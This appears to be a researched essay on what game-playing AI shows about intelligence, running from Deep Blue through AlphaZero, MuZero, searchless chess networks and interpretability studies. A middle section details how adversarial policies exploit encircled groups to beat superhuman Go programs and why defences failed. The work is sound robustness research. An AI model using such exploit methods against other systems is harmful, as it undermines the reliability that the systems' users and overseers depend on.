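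People could tell that Deep Blue was narrow without studying its mechanism. Davis notes that it had no way to state what checkmate was, or whether a bishop now on a black square would ever stand on a white one. In a sense the information was there, since the machine never moved a bishop to a square of the wrong colour and its scoring took account of bishops on opposite colours, but it could use this information only to choose moves. Learning the mechanism changed what people could infer from a win at chess. Before Deep Blue, a report that an unknown program had beaten the world champion would have been a reason to suspect general ability, but afterwards it was hardly any reason, because the program might just be searching.

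So Hofstadter was right to change his mind about chess. But the complaint about moving the goalposts is fair against anyone who changes their mind this way after every success. If people know they will dismiss a success once they learn how the machine achieved it, whatever the explanation, they should already give that success no weight, so they can't present the task beforehand as a test of intelligence.

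### Whether the new view predicts anything

A critic who has learned why chess was easier than expected should be able to predict which other tasks will be easy for the same reason and which won't. Asking for these predictions before the next machine succeeds is one way to tell whether the critic has learned something from chess or is only changing the standard to protect a conclusion.

The clearest example of an update is *AI as Sport*, a review by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. McCarthy (1997) argues that chess programs had replaced thought with computing power, and that they could do so only because a chess player has about 40 moves to choose from. A player of the board game Go can have up to 361. Even with perfect pruning, looking eight turns ahead in Go would mean scoring about 34 billion positions, which would take nearly three minutes at Deep Blue's speed, compared with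 0.015 seconds for chess. McCarthy also thought that Go required players to divide the board into regions and analyse them separately, which programs did badly.

McCarthy then proposed a new test, chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He predicted that people would play almost as well as on an ordinary board, because they would divide the wider board into parts, but that existing programs would be unable to search deeply. If the wider board offered four times as many moves, an eight-turn search would have to examine about 256 times as many positions in the best case. This prediction is about robustness, and anyone with a chess program could check it. McCarthy was right that the methods of the time would not be enough for Go, since the programs that eventually beat the best players used trained neural networks to guide the search.

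Other critics of the period did less well. The philosopher John Searle told the New York Times that chess was mathematically trivial because both players have perfect information, unlike in football or war. Go players also have perfect information, so by this reasoning programs should have played Go well, but they were still weak at it. Searle also argued that human intelligence requires consciousness. That may be true, but we can't use it to predict which tasks a machine will manage, so no success or failure could count against it. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go or filling in a tax form without getting audited. If the measure is arbitrary, a machine that passes it will teach us no more than Deep Blue did.

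Hofstadter had once put chess on a level with music and literature as a creative activity, but in 1996 he said that music and literature were different because they required a soul and dealt with emotions such as joy and resignation. This implies a real prediction, that no program without feelings will write great music. But his reasoning was much like his earlier argument that chess required general intelligence. In both cases he inferred that because people need certain qualities to do the task well, a machine must need them too. Deep Blue had just shown that this inference can fail, and he offered no account of machine composition that would explain why it should hold for music.

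The philosopher Tim van Gelder, in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* (1997), describes chess as a formal system, in which every position and move is well defined and nothing outside the board matters. He credits Deep Blue with real intelligence in chess and none in any other domain. Conversation and shopping need common sense, because nobody can list the options or say in advance what might be relevant. He expected AI researchers to solve the problem of common sense eventually, but thought it might take centuries.

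For conversation, at least, it took less than thirty years, as GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test shows. Van Gelder's timing was badly wrong, but his view was specific enough that we can now correct it. He was right that there was no simple way to adapt Deep Blue's abilities to everyday tasks. The systems that can converse learned to do so by training on enormous amounts of human writing.

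## AlphaGo, AlphaZero and the attack on Go programs

McCarthy had expected the methods that worked for chess to fail at Go, and for 18 years after Deep Blue's victory they did. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A player has about 250 moves to choose from each turn, and nobody had found a way of scoring an unfinished game that worked as well as counting pieces does in chess. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, four games to one.

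### A network that guides a search

AlphaGo used trained neural networks where Deep Blue had used hand-written scoring, as the philosopher Marta Halina describes in *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021). One network, which proposed moves, trained on 28.4 million positions from games by strong players until it could predict the player's next move 56% of the time. It then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. The other network estimated who would win. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game, because a network that saw many positions from the same game memorised the result and did badly on new games.

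Later versions combined the two. Given a position, a single network produces a probability for each move, called the policy, and an estimate of the result, called the value. The program then uses both in a Monte Carlo tree search. Unlike Deep Blue's alpha-beta search, this one spends most of its effort on a few promising lines. It builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating four steps, and each repetition is one simulation:

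1. Starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest selection score at each turn, until the line leaves the tree.
2. Add the new position to the tree.
3. Use the network to estimate the new position's value and the probabilities of the moves available there.
4. Include that value in the running average of every move along the line.

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the selection score as

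score = Q + P × [√T / (1 + N)] × c

Here Q is the move's average value so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P is the probability the network gave it. N is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and T is the sum of N over all the moves available in that position. The factor c is 1.25 + ln[(T + 19,653) / 19,652], which stays close to 1.25 until T reaches the thousands. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.

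Suppose that a player has two moves to choose from and the program has run 100 simulations:

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Network's probability (P) | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Simulations so far (N) | 80 | 20 |
| Average value (Q) | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Bonus | 0.108 | 0.179 |
| Selection score | 0.658 | 0.679 |

The next simulation tries B, although A has the higher probability and the higher average. If that simulation reaches a position with a value of only 0.08, B's average drops to 0.48 and its score to 0.652. A's score is now 0.659, so the search returns to A. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most simulations, a number that one freak estimate can't change much.

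The search can correct the network's mistakes, but it also depends on the network's probabilities to choose which moves to examine. Suppose a third move wins, but the network gives it a probability of only 0.001. An untried move starts with an average value of 0. If A's average stays at 0.55, the formula won't select the third move until the search has run about 50,000 simulations.

### Learning from games against itself

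AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, used no human games. Its network started with random settings and learned by self-play, in which the program plays both sides. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the version called AlphaZero. It runs 800 simulations for each move, with some random noise in the probabilities so that it sometimes tries unlikely moves. At the end of the game the result z is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

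(z − v)² − Σ π log p + a penalty for large settings

The first term is the squared error in the network's estimate v of the result. The second compares the network's probabilities p with π, the share of simulations that the search gave each move. In the example above, the search gave A 80% of the simulations and B 20%, while the network had given them probabilities of 70% and 30%. The second term is therefore 0.526, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.500 if the network's probabilities matched the search's shares.

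The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, so the network improves by learning to imitate the search. The improved network then makes the search better, and the cycle repeats. After three days of this training, AlphaGo Zero had passed the best human players, and it won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee.

### One procedure for chess, shogi and Go

DeepMind then used nearly the same procedure for three games. AlphaZero played 100 games against a leading program in each:

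| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Training games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 44 million |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 24 million |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 | 0 | 40 | 21 million |

For AlphaZero, engineers supplied the rules of each game, a way to represent the board and moves as a stack of grids, and a maximum game length. They also adjusted the training noise to the usual number of legal moves in each game. Everything else, including the network's design, stayed the same. Engineers could have reused much less of Deep Blue for shogi.

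Chess was a real test of the method because the network's design suited Go better. Such networks are good at detecting local patterns that mean the same thing anywhere on the board. Chess fits this less well, because pawns move only forwards and a queen can threaten a king from across the board. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, still calls it surprising that one architecture could play Go, chess and shogi, and credits AlphaZero as the first program that was both general and strong.

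However, only AlphaZero's method was general. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the network that beat Stockfish couldn't play shogi at all. AlphaZero is therefore strong evidence that one method can be reused across games, but no evidence that a network can transfer what it learns in one game to another.

MuZero, the next program, extended the method to tasks where the search had no simulator to use. AlphaZero's search had used the rules to work out which moves were legal, what position each one led to and whether the game was over. MuZero instead learned to predict what its search needed. One part of its network turned the board into a set of numbers, and another updated those numbers for each imagined move. The training did not require the numbers to describe a real board, only to lead to good predictions of the best moves, the final result and any points scored along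 the way.

Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. They also trained it on 57 Atari video games, and it beat the previous best program on 42 of them. Its learned model seemed to be less accurate for the Atari games. In Go, MuZero kept improving with searches a hundred times longer than those it had trained on, but in the Atari games extra search helped only a little and stopped helping after about 100 simulations.

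MuZero still had to practise on the real games, and its main Atari results took 20 billion frames of play per game. The method therefore suits tasks that have a clear score and that a program can easily attempt millions of times. Many tasks outside games don't meet these conditions, and the MuZero researchers also excluded games with hidden information, such as poker.

### The argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson

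The AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had been arguing since 2008 about "foom", the possibility that a single AI project could quickly outstrip the rest of the world. Hanson thought this unlikely because ability in any field depends mostly on accumulated knowledge and on specialised components from many companies. Yudkowsky thought that a better basic design, or architecture, could matter much more.

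In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. It discarded everything people had learned about Go over centuries, and became stronger by doing so. It was simpler than the earlier versions and was built by a single laboratory. In about two years, programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than all of them, without any AI improving its own design. Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo wasn't a general AI, but thought it could still be informative about how quickly abilities can grow and how much simple algorithms can do.

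Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero had added one more. The existing tools had not come close to producing a system with broad abilities, and programmers solve most problems by combining tools in complicated ways. He thought one more tool was little evidence either way, and that it would be better to look at how complex the most broadly capable systems are, including the human brain.

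Hanson was in effect claiming that AlphaGo Zero's success was about as probable on his view as on Yudkowsky's. That is a reasonable reply about a single game, but AlphaZero, which appeared less than two months later, was a better test. Chess programs had the decades of accumulated knowledge and specialised parts that Hanson considered important, and a method developed for Go did better without them. This supported Yudkowsky's view, at least for tasks with known rules and a clear result, though it left open whether broad abilities would also come from something simple.

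In a later comment on Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo made much the same point about GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that used a simple, standard architecture and a great deal of computing power to beat more specialised programs. Those models are much better evidence on Hanson's question than any Go program, because a single trained model can do many different tasks. They support Yudkowsky's view of architecture but don't settle whether one project could outstrip everyone else.

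### Planning without general understanding

Halina compares AlphaGo with animals that seem to solve problems by insight, which psychologists define as reaching a complete solution suddenly, without trial and error. One raven faced meat hanging on a string too long to pull up at once. After a few pecks at the string, it pulled up a length, stood on it and reached down for more, and it repeated this without error until it had the meat. Researchers who credit a bird with insight usually suppose that it can run through a course of action in its head and that it understands general properties of objects, such as rigidity or weight, that apply to many other problems.

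Halina argues that AlphaGo has the first ability. It tests moves in simulated games before choosing one, and the bonus for rarely tried moves takes it beyond what worked in training. It lacks the second ability because everything it has learned is about standard Go on a 19-by-19 board. Human players adapt easily to variants such as Tibetan Go, in which a player earns extra points for occupying all four corners, but AlphaGo can't play them successfully.

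These are variants of the same task, so AlphaGo's failure shows a lack of robustness as well as a lack of transfer. Its search is flexible only where the network's estimates are reliable, and changing the scoring makes them unreliable. Engineers would have to retrain the program for Tibetan Go, though they could probably use the same method. Miller's crows reversed a learned preference for floating objects within 30 trials, whereas AlphaZero needed 21 million games to learn Go from scratch.

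AlphaGo introduced moves that changed how professionals think about Go. Halina doesn't conclude that it is uncreative, but she takes these moves as evidence that a system can transform a field without general understanding. That seems right, and it makes an original solution weak evidence that the ability behind it will transfer to other tasks. A search through positions nobody has studied can find original moves in Go without being useful elsewhere.

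### How a weak player beat KataGo

AlphaGo's loss to Lee in their fourth game was an early sign that such programs could misjudge positions badly. The loss followed Lee's 78th move, which the London Review of Books (2016) called a moment of "apparently inexplicable intuition". Earlier in the match, Yudkowsky (2016) had discussed in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* how AlphaGo's games looked evenly balanced to human players until the machine won. He later added a note that the loss had at least partly invalidated the post.

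The clearest evidence comes from attacks on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the network's internal settings.

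The first attacker beat KataGo, when KataGo played without search, by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers blocked this trick with a simple rule, then trained another attacker with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The new attacker found a weakness involving encircled groups. It builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. In Go, a group with no empty points next to it comes off the board, so KataGo has to act to save the ring. KataGo has many chances to do this but usually misses them. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it loses the whole ring.

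With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is much stronger than any person, but it still lost 97% of its games to the attacker. With 10 million simulations, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games. Human amateurs could beat the attacker, but somebody who knew only that the attacker had beaten KataGo would have wrongly concluded that it was probably the best Go player in the world.

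People can use the same trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without computer help. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players used the trick against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, so the weakness wasn't unique to KataGo.

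### Three attempts to remove the weakness

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions with encircled groups, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this defence and two others would also stop new attackers.

In the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training the attacker against the improved KataGo. The third defence used a different kind of network. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that this led it to learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, which failed on large rings. The researchers therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the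 board directly. The program played at about the level of the best humans and won two of its three games against professionals.

| Program | Simulations per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | None | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | 1 million | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on encircled groups | 4,096 | 65% |
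| KataGo, December 2023, trained on encircled groups | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on encircled groups | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers differ from row to row, so the table doesn't rank the defences. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), an article about the same research. The researchers had trained a stronger attacker by the time of the later 56% figure, so that figure doesn't mean that KataGo got worse.

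All the attackers in the table used encircled groups. Their attacks differed mostly in the size and shape of the ring and of the stones inside it. People find these variations about equally easy to deal with, but a defence KataGo had learned against one often failed against another. Tseng and colleagues also found a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The attacker using this trick won 91% of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations per move.

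The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the program from the arms race at 512 simulations per move, but only 4% at 4,096. The researchers think that training against a much larger collection of attacks might still work. The obstacle was that finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

### Why self-play left the weakness in place

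The vision transformer's failure counts against the idea that KataGo's type of network causes the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only itself meets an opponent with the same weaknesses. If neither side can attack a ring effectively, rings usually survive, and the network learns from the results that rings are safe.

Two later papers support this explanation in other games. In chess, *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a position that the network rated as good for White when it was good for Black. The ordinary search avoided the position, so self-play produced no games from it that could correct the mistake. A search modified to seek out such positions added it to the training games.

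*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) examines two small games for which perfect play is known. It looks for self-play games in which a player won from a lost position because the opponent also made mistakes. Such a game trains the network to overvalue the position. Ordinary AlphaZero training failed sharply where perfect play depended on one hidden regularity, but it succeeded when the researchers added a training signal about that regularity. Both games are much simpler than Go, so the result shows that self-play can cause this kind of error, but not that it caused KataGo's.

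The design of the search explains why searching for longer only partly helps. Silver and colleagues note that averaging the values of many positions tends to cancel the network's errors, whereas alpha-beta search can carry the largest error to the root of the tree. But errors cancel only if some are too high and others too low. If the network overrates every position with a threatened ring, the average will be too high as well. To correct this, the search has to reach positions where the capture is obvious, and it may rarely do so if the network gives the attacker's moves a low probability.

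### What a superhuman average shows

A program's high win rate reliably predicts its results only against opponents like those it has already played. Suppose that 1 ordinary game in 10,000 leads to a threatened ring, and that a program wins 3% of those games and 99% of the others. It will win 98.99% of ordinary games, compared with 99% for a program without the weakness. A run of victories over ordinary opponents is about as probable for either program, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Somebody who watched 1,000 of these games would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one threatened ring. But the program will win only 3% of its games against an opponent who knows how to make a ring every time.

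This is roughly what happened with KataGo. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. KataGo's strength in ordinary games was real, and it is still a good predictor of how KataGo will do in other ordinary games. But it was little evidence that KataGo could withstand an opponent looking for a mistake, even though KataGo had trained against an opponent trying to win.

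Programs from different developers shared the weakness, as did the transformer program that Tseng's group trained from scratch. So somebody who uses self-play for a new game should expect strong average play, but should also look for whole classes of positions that the program misjudges. Some known gaps in Go are elementary. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) mentions that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders, a pattern of repeated threats that beginners learn.

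### Whether human experts have similar blind spots

Human Go players misjudged whole classes of moves too. Halina reports that professionals before AlphaGo believed they were getting close to perfection after some 3,000 years of play. They learned proverbs such as "the second line is the route to defeat" and standard sequences, called joseki, that they thought were fair to both sides. AlphaGo won while sometimes playing repeatedly on the second line and often leaving a joseki unfinished to play elsewhere. Halina compares the professionals' habits to functional fixedness, the difficulty people have in seeing a new use for a familiar object.

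These errors probably survived for the same reason as KataGo's. Professionals learned from each other and played each other, so an error they all shared didn't lose anyone a game until an outside opponent exposed it.

But the human errors were much less serious. Playing an inferior joseki puts a professional slightly behind against an equal opponent, whereas KataGo loses a won game to a player whom amateurs can beat. People also repair such errors more easily. A beginner who hears the danger of an encircled group explained in a few sentences can then recognise rings of other sizes and shapes. KataGo trained extensively on such positions and still failed on new variations.

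The comparison is not entirely fair, because nobody has searched for human weaknesses in the same way. KataGo's attackers played an enormous number of games against a fixed copy of it and could look up how it would evaluate any position. A professional tested this way, with no memory of earlier games, might also show surprising weaknesses. In practice, a professional who loses a ring of stones will watch for rings in the next game. The fixed copy of KataGo can't learn from a loss, so the same trick keeps working until somebody retrains it.

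## Networks that choose moves without search

AlphaZero's network guides an external search, but a trained network can also choose actions without one. It then acts as a policy, a function that maps the current situation directly to an action. If such a system seems to plan ahead, either the planning happens inside the network or there is no planning.

### The tunnel in Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks and scores by knocking bricks out. In 2015 DeepMind published a program that learned Breakout and other Atari games from the screen and the score, and matched or beat human experts at many of them. In Breakout it learned to hit one part of the wall until it opened a tunnel. The ball then bounced around above the wall and destroyed bricks quickly. According to a widely shared video, the program "realizes" after 240 minutes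 of training that tunnelling is the best way to win.

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, replied that the program had no concept of a tunnel or a wall, only responses to particular situations. He compared the video's claim to the "overattributions" that animal psychologists warn about. Tunnelling alone can't show whether he is right, because it scores so well that a program trained to maximise its score would probably learn it with or without a concept of a wall. This makes the likelihood ratio close to 1.

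Marcus therefore relies on tests that change the game slightly. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, a more efficient successor to the program in the video, on ordinary Breakout, then tested it on altered versions without further training. They compared it with their own program, which learns explicit rules about cause and effect and uses them to plan.

| Version of Breakout | A3C, average score | A3C with object information, average score | Kansky's program, average score |
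|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Not reported | Not reported | 36.3 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Extra wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Target that moves when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

These results are good evidence that A3C wasn't robust, since a person who can play Breakout would hardly notice a slightly higher paddle. They are weaker evidence about the program in the video, which Kansky's group didn't test. Without A3C's score on the ordinary game, nobody can say how far its score fell. It also trained on only 200,000 frames, a tiny fraction of MuZero's total.

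The higher paddle doesn't test the concept of a wall either. It may just have produced images that the network couldn't process properly. The extra wall is a fairer test because the player has to aim around it. A3C did badly on that test even with information about the objects on the screen.

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) examined another Breakout program by highlighting the parts of the screen that affected its decisions. The program entered and left a "tunneling mode" within a single frame, although the researchers had expected possible tunnel locations to affect its decisions from early in the game. It had a tunneling strategy, but they found no sign that it was working towards a tunnel from the start.

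### Strong chess from a single position

Chess is a harder test for a policy, because Deep Blue and AlphaZero both depended on search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used the search-based program Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each move and produced 15.3 billion estimates, the equivalent of 24 years of computing. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict these estimates. The network predicts a value for every legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest value without generating the opponent's reply.

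The largest network had 270 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move (95.6%). Memorised positions can't explain this, since only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data and there were about 57 training estimates for every parameter.

The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, and the paper was first titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. The network's rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap: the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, people resign lost games while programs play on, and programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for such networks because their measured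 strength depends so much on the opponents.

The network had two odd weaknesses. It received only the current position, so it couldn't tell when it was about to repeat a position for the third time, which makes the game a draw. It also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, whether it took three moves or five, so the network could switch between winning plans without completing any of them.

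Ruoss and colleagues added software to deal with both problems. When the network rated all its top five moves above 99%, the software checked those ratings against Stockfish's evaluation and, if the two agreed, played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest. The system therefore had some help from search, though only after it had reached a winning position. Without this help, the network would probably waste more won games.

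Stockfish did an enormous amount of searching to label the training examples before the network played its first game. This training procedure, unlike AlphaZero's, can be reused only where an expert can label billions of examples.

### Unfamiliar boards

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested the robustness of a similar network. They trained it to predict Stockfish's top move after removing from the training data all positions that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens.

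The network made legal moves in all ordinary test positions, 97% of those with extra pieces and 90% of artificial ones with up to 15 knights. Its agreement with Stockfish's first choice fell much more, from 56% in ordinary positions to 30% in those with extra pieces and 2% in those with many knights. Agreement understates the network's skill where several moves are equally good, but a drop to 2% is hard to explain that way.

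The researchers also had the network play whole games. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third at ordinary chess and fifth at Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row. On Lichess, where it faced people as well as programs, its ratings for the two games were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches in the same way from any starting position, whereas people rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns. If so, the shuffle made the network's human opponents play worse too, so its Lichess rating did not reflect how much its own play had declined.

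In a third game, Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing everything White has instead of by checkmate. The network came last in the tournament, but it won 76 of its 250 games as Black. Nothing in its training had rewarded that goal, but capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess, so a habit it learned there was still useful.

### Looking ahead inside the network

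In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether a network calculates future moves internally when it has no outside search. They studied Leela Chess Zero, a program similar to AlphaZero, with its search switched off. Each of the network's 15 layers computes numbers called activations for every square of the board, so researchers can study which squares matter to a decision.

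The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that had one best line of play and that this network solved but a weaker one did not. In each line, the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. A network that responded only to patterns in the current position would not need to represent the third move.

The first technique was probing, training a small, simple program to extract a particular piece of information from a network's activations. Jenner's probe identified the square where the third move would land with 92% accuracy. On a copy of the network with random settings, a probe reached only 15%, so the probe wasn't computing the answer by itself.

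A probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Activation patching tests this by changing the activations, much as Pfungst made head movements on purpose to see whether Hans would respond:

1. Run the network on a puzzle and record the probability it gives the correct move.
2. Run it on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece removed, on which that move is no longer best.
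3. Run it on the original puzzle again, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board.
4. Measure how much the probability of the correct move falls.

When the researchers did this in layer 10 for the square where the third move would land, the average effect was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any of the 61 squares not directly involved would, on average, reduce 50% only to 37%. In a separate experiment, they cut a single connection that carried information from the third move's square to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to reduce 50% to 18% or less.

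So the network did look ahead, even without an outside search. The experiments followed only one line of moves, and they don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play, because the puzzles were unusually hard and it had solved all of them. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh seemed close to the limit of how far ahead it could look. In puzzles with two promising lines, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network switch to the other, which suggests that it considers alternatives.

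Cruz also found that the mechanism varied with the type of position. The connection that Jenner's group had cut mattered much more when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move. Leela's learned look-ahead seems more uneven than Deep Blue's search, which applied the same procedure to every legal position, so Leela's success in one type of position is weaker evidence of success in another.

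### Correct moves that the network doesn't play

Even when look-ahead works, the network may not play the move that look-ahead finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different move. Jenner's tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was still working.

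About 87% of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers favoured safe play, so they adjusted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment raised its success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, although it now failed 129 puzzles it had previously solved. Favouring safe play probably helps in most games but hurts in the rare positions that need a sacrifice.

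*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an even simpler failure in a newer Leela network. White could give checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers traced the error to a part of the calculation that put too much weight on defence. This is the kind of characteristic error that signature testing looks for, because a program that tried every legal move and checked for mate could not make it. Someone who knew only that the network looked several moves ahead would have wrongly predicted that it would choose the checkmate.

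### A board reconstructed from lists of moves

Leela's network receives the board as input, but Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network to play legal moves in Othello without telling it the rules or that there was a board. In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight grid, and each move turns over any enemy discs trapped in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The network received only sequences of moves, such as "A4", and learned to predict a legal next move. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, note that the version they studied was trained on randomly chosen legal moves, so strategy would not have helped it predict them.

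Li's group found that probes could read the state of each square from the network's activations. When they altered the activations to change a disc's colour, the network's predictions changed to fit the new board. Many researchers took this as evidence of a world model, which *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) defines as a representation of a world that ideally preserves that world's structure. A network that had only memorised common sequences of moves would have no representation of the board to alter.

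We can't tell how the network computes the board just from knowing that the board is correct. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and three other researchers reported that the network seemed to use many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board, instead of one general procedure for turning discs over. Sandmann and colleagues mention a similar finding that networks solved arithmetic problems with a collection of rules of thumb.

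These findings don't contradict Li's, because many small rules can together produce a correct board. But such rules might fail on an arrangement that was rare in training, whereas a general procedure would work after any legal sequence of moves. In ordinary games the two could be almost impossible to tell apart.

### Taxi routes and a disputed map

For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each example gave the start, the destination and a list of turns, and the network learned to predict the next turn. The best network made legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from its routes looked little like Manhattan. The networks also did much worse when forced to take detours. The researchers concluded that the networks' world models were incoherent.

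Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the best network's activations and found a good map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell at least 90% of the time from the activations when the taxi was there. Given a location and a turn, a probe identified the next intersection correctly 89% of the time. They also used a version of activation patching to replace the taxi's encoded location with another, and the network then usually chose the turn that was right for the new location.

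According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network failed mainly because it lost track of the taxi's location. It stored 4,516 intersections in overlapping patterns of activation, so it could confuse one with another when the signal for the taxi's location was weak. This happened mostly on long journeys. The test destinations were typically 32 turns away, compared with nine in training. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct location, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the share of successful detours rose from 63% to 72%.

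This is strong evidence that the network had a map and used it, so Vafa's group was wrong to infer from the network's bad routes that its map was bad. But the network probably didn't fail only because it lost track of its location, since 28% of detours still failed when the researchers reinforced the correct location.

The original conclusion holds up better for networks trained on other kinds of routes:

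| Training routes | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | Rides without an illegal turn | Successful detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes with some variation | 17.1% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random routes | 99.6% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random routes, smaller network | 99.7% | 96.7% | 77.5% |

The networks in the second and third rows had the same design, so the difference between them comes from their training. Shortest routes seldom show what to do after a wrong turn, and random routes cover the streets more thoroughly. As with the pigeons that learned to match pictures, more varied training seems to have helped.

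The smaller network in the last row comes from a later paper, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), which reports that adding layers improved performance substantially, while widening each layer hardly helped. The test journeys stayed within the range of the training journeys, because failure on a much longer trip might reflect poor planning instead of a poor map.
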